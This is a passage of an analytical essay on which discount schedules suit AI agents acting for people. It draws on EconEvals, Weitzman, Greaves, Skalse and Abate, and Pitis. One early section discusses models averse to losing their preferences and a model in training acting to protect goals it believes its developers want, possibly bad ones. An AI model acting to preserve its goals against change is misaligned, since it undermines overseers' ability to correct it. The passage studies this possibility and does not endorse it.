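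GPT-4o's discount rates for six months and one year in *EconEvals* suggest that today it would accept $102.53 in a year in place of $100 in six months. If it applies the same rates to the same delays six months from now, it would then require $103.25 for the same wait. So if the later sum were $103, it should choose to wait when asked today but take the $100 when asked again in six months. The difference of 72 cents is too small to rely on, because the sums on offer rose in steps of 50 cents or a dollar. But the same method would work with a model whose rate fell more as the delay grew.

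A proper test would repeat the same choice at a later date, with no new information, and vary whether the model can see its earlier decision. A model that starts each conversation without memory of the last has no earlier discount weights to carry forward, so any declining curve it has may restart by default. If it can see the old plan, it might keep to it simply because the plan is there. The money pump described earlier requires the model to reverse its earlier choice, so nobody yet knows whether it would work on a language model.

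Mazeika and colleagues tested how models regard changes in their own preferences by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped and asking the model to compare them with other futures. Larger models were more averse to losing strongly held preferences. The flips had nothing to do with time, but a sophisticated agent with a sliding discount schedule would have a similar motive to stop its later self from changing its plans. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their preferences.

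Questions about money could also miss a concern for the future that matters more for safety. A model in training might reason about how its actions would shape later models, and act to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning could lead a model to preserve bad goals.

A model might reason this way out of loyalty to its developers' aims rather than patience. But the reasoning makes sense only if effects beyond the current task matter, and a choice between $100 now and $105 next month would not show whether they matter to the model. The discount rates in *EconEvals* are too low to discourage this reasoning. At 11.4% a year, the highest overall rate in that study, an effect on a model trained six months later would keep 94% of its value.

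## Which discount schedule to give an agent that acts for people

An agent that invests a family's savings or advises a ministry on flood defences must compare costs and benefits at different dates on other people's behalf. Its designers could give it a constant market rate, the rate implied by its users' own choices, a hazard rate with no pure time preference, or an average over the disputed rates.

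### How much weight each schedule gives the far future

Suppose something produces one unit of value every year forever. At a constant rate r, this stream is worth 1/r units today, and the share of that value that comes after year T is e^(−rT). If the rate instead follows a gamma distribution, the stream is worth β/(α−1), and the share after year T is

(β/(β+T))^(α−1)

Adults showed an average discount rate of about 33% a year in a combined analysis of many experiments cited in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

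| Schedule | Value today of one unit a year forever | Share after year 100 | Share after year 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% a year, from people's choices | 3 | almost none | almost none |
| 4% a year, a market return | 25 | 2% | almost none |
| Average fitted to Weitzman's survey | 41 | 23% | 5% |
| 0.1% hazard, no pure time preference | 1,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Simple hyperbola, 1/(1+0.04t) | infinite | 100% | 100% |

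The survey schedule and the market return both have a mean rate of 4%, but they would lead an agent to act very differently. Suppose a policy would raise the yearly value by 10% from year 100 onwards. An agent with the survey schedule would give up about eleven months of today's value for it, while an agent that discounts at a constant 4% would give up 17 days.

The hyperbola also has a mean rate of 4%, but its total has no limit. The first 100 years contribute 40 units, and the first 10,000 contribute 150. An agent with this schedule cannot rank two endless streams by their totals, because both are infinite. It would need an end date, which would affect its decisions.

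The 4% rate applies to money, while the 0.1% rate applies to welfare. Under Stern's assumptions about growth, a 0.1% hazard becomes a 1.4% discount rate on consumption, which puts 25% of the total value after year 100 and 0.4% after year 400. An agent may need both rates. If the same people pay the cost and receive the benefit, and the agent could invest their money instead, it should not accept a safe project that earns less than a safe investment.

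That reasoning is weaker when the effects fall on people who have no say. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves (2017) contrasts two views of a democratic government's role. The economist Stephen Marglin held that it should reflect only the preferences of people alive now, while Arthur Pigou called it a trustee for unborn generations. A personal assistant is closer to the government Marglin described, while an agent that plans dams is more like Pigou's trustee.

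### When a near-zero rate takes over

A constant stream is worth 1/r, so its expected value depends heavily on the lowest rates. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the right rate is 4% but gives a 1% chance to a rate of 0.01%. The 4% rate contributes about 25 to the expected value and the 0.01% rate contributes 100, so about 80% of the total comes from a rate the agent considers almost certainly wrong.

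Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, combines this effect with uncertainty about climate change. In most economic models, warming removes a percentage of consumption, a loss that matters less as people grow richer. Weitzman subtracts the harm directly from welfare, which may suit damage to health or wildlife that money cannot replace. Pure time preference is then the only reason to discount the harm, however fast consumption grows. With growth of 2%, an η of 2 and no pure time preference, people today would give up 0.4% of their consumption to prevent 4°C of warming in 150 years under the usual assumption, and 7.5% under his. An agent that discounted every kind of harm at the rate for money would miss this difference.

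Weitzman then adds uncertainty about the warming. If carbon dioxide doubles, the eventual warming is about 1.2/(1−f) degrees, where f measures how strongly warming causes further warming. This is 3.4 degrees at f = 0.65 and 24 degrees at f = 0.95. A value of f near 1 produces enormous warming, just as a δ near zero produces an enormous present value. He assumes that the probability density falls linearly to zero as f approaches 1 and as δ approaches 0, and concludes that the expected discounted harm is still infinite.

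His proof does not establish this, because it shows only that harm multiplied by probability density grows without limit as δ approaches zero and f approaches 1 together. The range of such combinations shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. In the long run, expected yearly harm grows as ln t while the averaged discount factor falls as 1/t², so later years add less and less. Any positive density at δ = 0, as in the simple hyperbola, would make the total infinite.

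Weitzman calls the model "reverse engineered", and his practical warning applies even when the total is finite. He points out that an analyst can always remove an infinite total by ruling out extreme values, but the remaining total may be very large and depend on an arbitrary cut-off. For the simple hyperbola, ruling out rates below 0.1% gives a total of 80 units. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01% gives 136, and lowering it to 0.001% gives 193. A designer could not use any evidence to determine which of these cut-offs is right. The schedule fitted to the survey is much less sensitive to the cut-off, because rates below 0.1% supply only about 1% of its total. But that share depends on the shape of the fitted curve, since the survey provides little evidence about such low rates.

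### Whether to average over moral views

Weitzman's averaging treats disputes about future interest rates and disputes about ethics the same way. Greaves notes that Arrow and colleagues think the two "require different approaches" but give no argument for this and propose no alternative for moral uncertainty.

There is at least one good argument for treating moral disagreement differently from factual disagreement. To average discount factors, an agent has to decide how much a unit of consumption today is worth on each view. When the views differ about facts, it can work this out from people's consumption. With logarithmic utility, for example, an extra unit today does the same good in every scenario. When the views differ about ethics, the agent has no such basis for comparison. Suppose it gives equal credence to two moral views, one that discounts future welfare at 0.1% a year and another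 that discounts it at 2%. If it assumes that both views value today's welfare equally, 87% of the total weight falls after year 100. If it instead assumes that both give the same total value to a constant stream of welfare, only 52% does. Both assumptions sound fair, and neither moral view determines which is right.

There is also no date on which everyone will learn which moral view is right. An agent unsure about interest rates can update its discount schedule as rates change, but it may have no similar evidence to observe about ethics.

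*Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner, 2020) considers planners who each have their own theory of how to value welfare over time but accept that they may change their minds. It shows that all such planners agree on the long-run discount rate. As a rough analogy, if an interest rate switches at random between 1% and 7%, its long-run forward rate is the same whichever rate comes first. The result does not apply to planners who are certain of their theory, and the planners it does cover may still disagree about discount rates for nearer dates.

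An agent could also avoid choosing a single rate. Greaves describes methods for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities, including judging each policy by the probabilities least favourable to it. The same idea works for disputed rates. Most specialists in the survey by Drupp and colleagues accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. A dollar in a century is worth 37 cents today at 1% and 5 cents at 3%. An agent that had to satisfy both rates would not spend 20 cents now to gain a dollar in a century, because the gain is worth only 5 cents at 3%. It would also refuse to take 20 cents now if this caused a dollar of harm in a century, since that harm amounts to 37 cents at 1%. An agent that averaged would approve one or the other.

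The drawback is that the agent would turn down some worthwhile long-term projects. This caution seems reasonable for decisions it makes alone, because it limits both large present sacrifices for distant gains and harm passed on to later generations. For larger decisions, the agent could report the result at each discount rate and leave the moral choice to people.

### Learning the rate from people

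Letting the agent learn a discount schedule from its users may not avoid these questions. People's choices usually look hyperbolic, but Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found in *Complexity and Time* that much of this pattern comes from difficulty with the arithmetic.

Participants in one experiment valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments described in an equally complicated way, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. The second payment is worth about $31 whatever a person's time preferences. Participants undervalued payments that were reduced a few times and overvalued payments that were reduced many times, the same pattern that delays produce. For real delays, the implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year. In the version without delays, it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much.

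Among participants who were sure of their answers and gave the same answer twice, discount rates declined only a tenth as much as among the others. Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. That figure is less certain than the first comparison, because confident people may differ from others in other ways. But choices also became more hyperbolic when participants had to work out the amounts or dates from algebra under a time limit, which supports the same explanation. The delayed dollars were hypothetical, though real food vouchers gave similar results.

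Some extra preference for immediate rewards seems to be real and not the result of errors, but it is much smaller than the shape of the curve suggests. When the researchers postponed both payments by the same few months, participants became more patient by about 4 percentage points a year. The version without delays showed the opposite effect. An agent that copied the whole curve would mostly copy mistakes that its users would want it to correct.

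A second difficulty is that the agent has to learn what people want as well as how they discount. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study what an observer can infer from behaviour alone. In their example, a naive person joins a gym but then goes home without exercising, a sophisticated person never joins, and a resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same goals and the same discount curve. An observer who assumes the wrong type will draw the wrong conclusion about how much the person values exercise.

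The timing of benefits can also be ambiguous. Suppose someone gives the next step half the weight of the present, and turns down option B to take 20 units now. B might have given 30 units one step later, worth 15 to them today, or it might have given 15 units at once. Both explanations fit all the person's choices if they have nothing to decide at the later step. An agent that acted for this person but gave the next step a weight of 0.9 would choose B under the first explanation, because B would be worth 27, and take the 20 units under the second.

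Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly any task that is certain to end, if the learner and the observed person discount the first step differently. Even unlimited observations do not remove it. An agent therefore cannot learn goals from impatient people's choices and then safely pursue those goals with more patience. It also needs to find out when the benefits arrive, for instance by asking. Skalse and Abate's main results cover only tasks that end.

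### Extinction risk as a reason for impatience

The remaining candidate uses only a hazard rate, but the right hazard depends on whom the agent acts for. Growiec and Prettner separate an individual's risk of death from humanity's risk of extinction. If the risk of death is 1.25% a year and the risk of extinction is 0.1%, a selfish person discounts for both, at about 1.35% a year. A family that cares equally about its descendants and has enough children to replace those who die discounts only for extinction, at 0.1%.

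Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that believing extinction is more likely weakens the incentive to prevent it. If people come to believe that the extinction risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the present value of a constant stream falls from 1,000 units to 100. Long-term investments then look less attractive, including those that might prevent extinction.

They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI. This exception covers many of the measures that matter. For these, greater danger makes prevention more valuable. Permanently cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would add 900 units, whereas cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% would add 500. The paradox holds for measures that remove one danger but leave the others. Preventing a single 1% chance of extinction this year is worth 10 units if the later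 risk is 0.1% a year, but only 1 unit if it is 1%.

An agent sees no benefit in lowering a hazard that is built into its fixed discount rate, so designers should put any hazard it can affect in its forecasts instead. A fixed rate also leaves out changes in risk that the agent doesn't cause. If the risk were 0.1% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, a stream of one unit a year, discounted only for that risk, would be worth about 9,100 units. A fixed rate of 0.1% would put its value at 1,000.

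### Why copies need a shared reference date

Any declining schedule also needs a date to count from. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what goes wrong without one, using an agent that chooses each day between play and work. Play is worth 0.5 units and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. The best plan, worth 3.2 units, is to play today and work every day after that. But an agent that resets both aims to equal weight each morning plays every day, which is worth only 1 unit.

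The agent can keep to its plan by carrying its weights forward, as the two-member group that discounted at 1% and 7% could. On the second day, play then has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing is worth 0.25 and working is worth 0.27, so the agent works. Pitis proves that an agent serving people with different discount factors cannot generally be consistent if its rewards depend only on the current situation. To be consistent, it has to remember one extra number for each person.

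Two copies of an agent that start on different days can disagree about what to do for the same people, even though each is consistent over time. Suppose one copy starts on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each gives every date a fixed weight of 1/(1+t), where t is the number of days after its own start. On Tuesday, the first copy values a unit on Wednesday at two thirds of a unit now, and the second values it at half. If offered 16 units now or 30 on Wednesday, the first would wait and the second would take the 16.

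A trader could profit from this without waiting for anyone's preferences to change. Suppose that on Tuesday the first copy holds 16 units and the second holds a claim to 30 on Wednesday. The first would pay up to 4 units to exchange its 16 for the claim, because it values the 30 at 20. The second would pay up to 1 unit to make the opposite exchange. If the trader arranges the swap and charges them 3 and 0.5 units, the people they act for still have 16 units and a claim to 30, but have lost 3.5 units in fees.

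If both copies counted from Monday, they would agree. A copy that knows the shared date can calculate the discount weights without remembering the earlier days. When the decline comes from uncertainty about a hazard or an interest rate, the copies must also share their evidence, or they may hold different beliefs about the same risk. A constant rate needs no reference date, which is a practical advantage for a system that runs as thousands of short-lived copies.

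Any shared reference date makes the copies consistent, but an older date makes them more patient. The schedule fitted to Weitzman's survey has a forward rate of 4% at the reference date and 1.6% a century later. A very old date would also give people at that time lasting control over decisions that affect later generations, which Pitis counts as a strong objection to strict consistency.

He proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the agent mixes carried-forward weights with fresh ones at every step. In one test, the agent's preferences shifted over ten steps from frequent play to occasional play. By the first day's standards, its behaviour was worth 2.64 units with only fresh weights and 3.2 with only carried-forward weights, but in the second case it ignored the new preferences forever. With 90% carried-forward weights, the agent played once, worked for 14 steps and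 then played every tenth step, which was worth 3.1. If an agent had many copies, they would all have to adopt the fresh weights at the same time, or the trader's opportunity would return.
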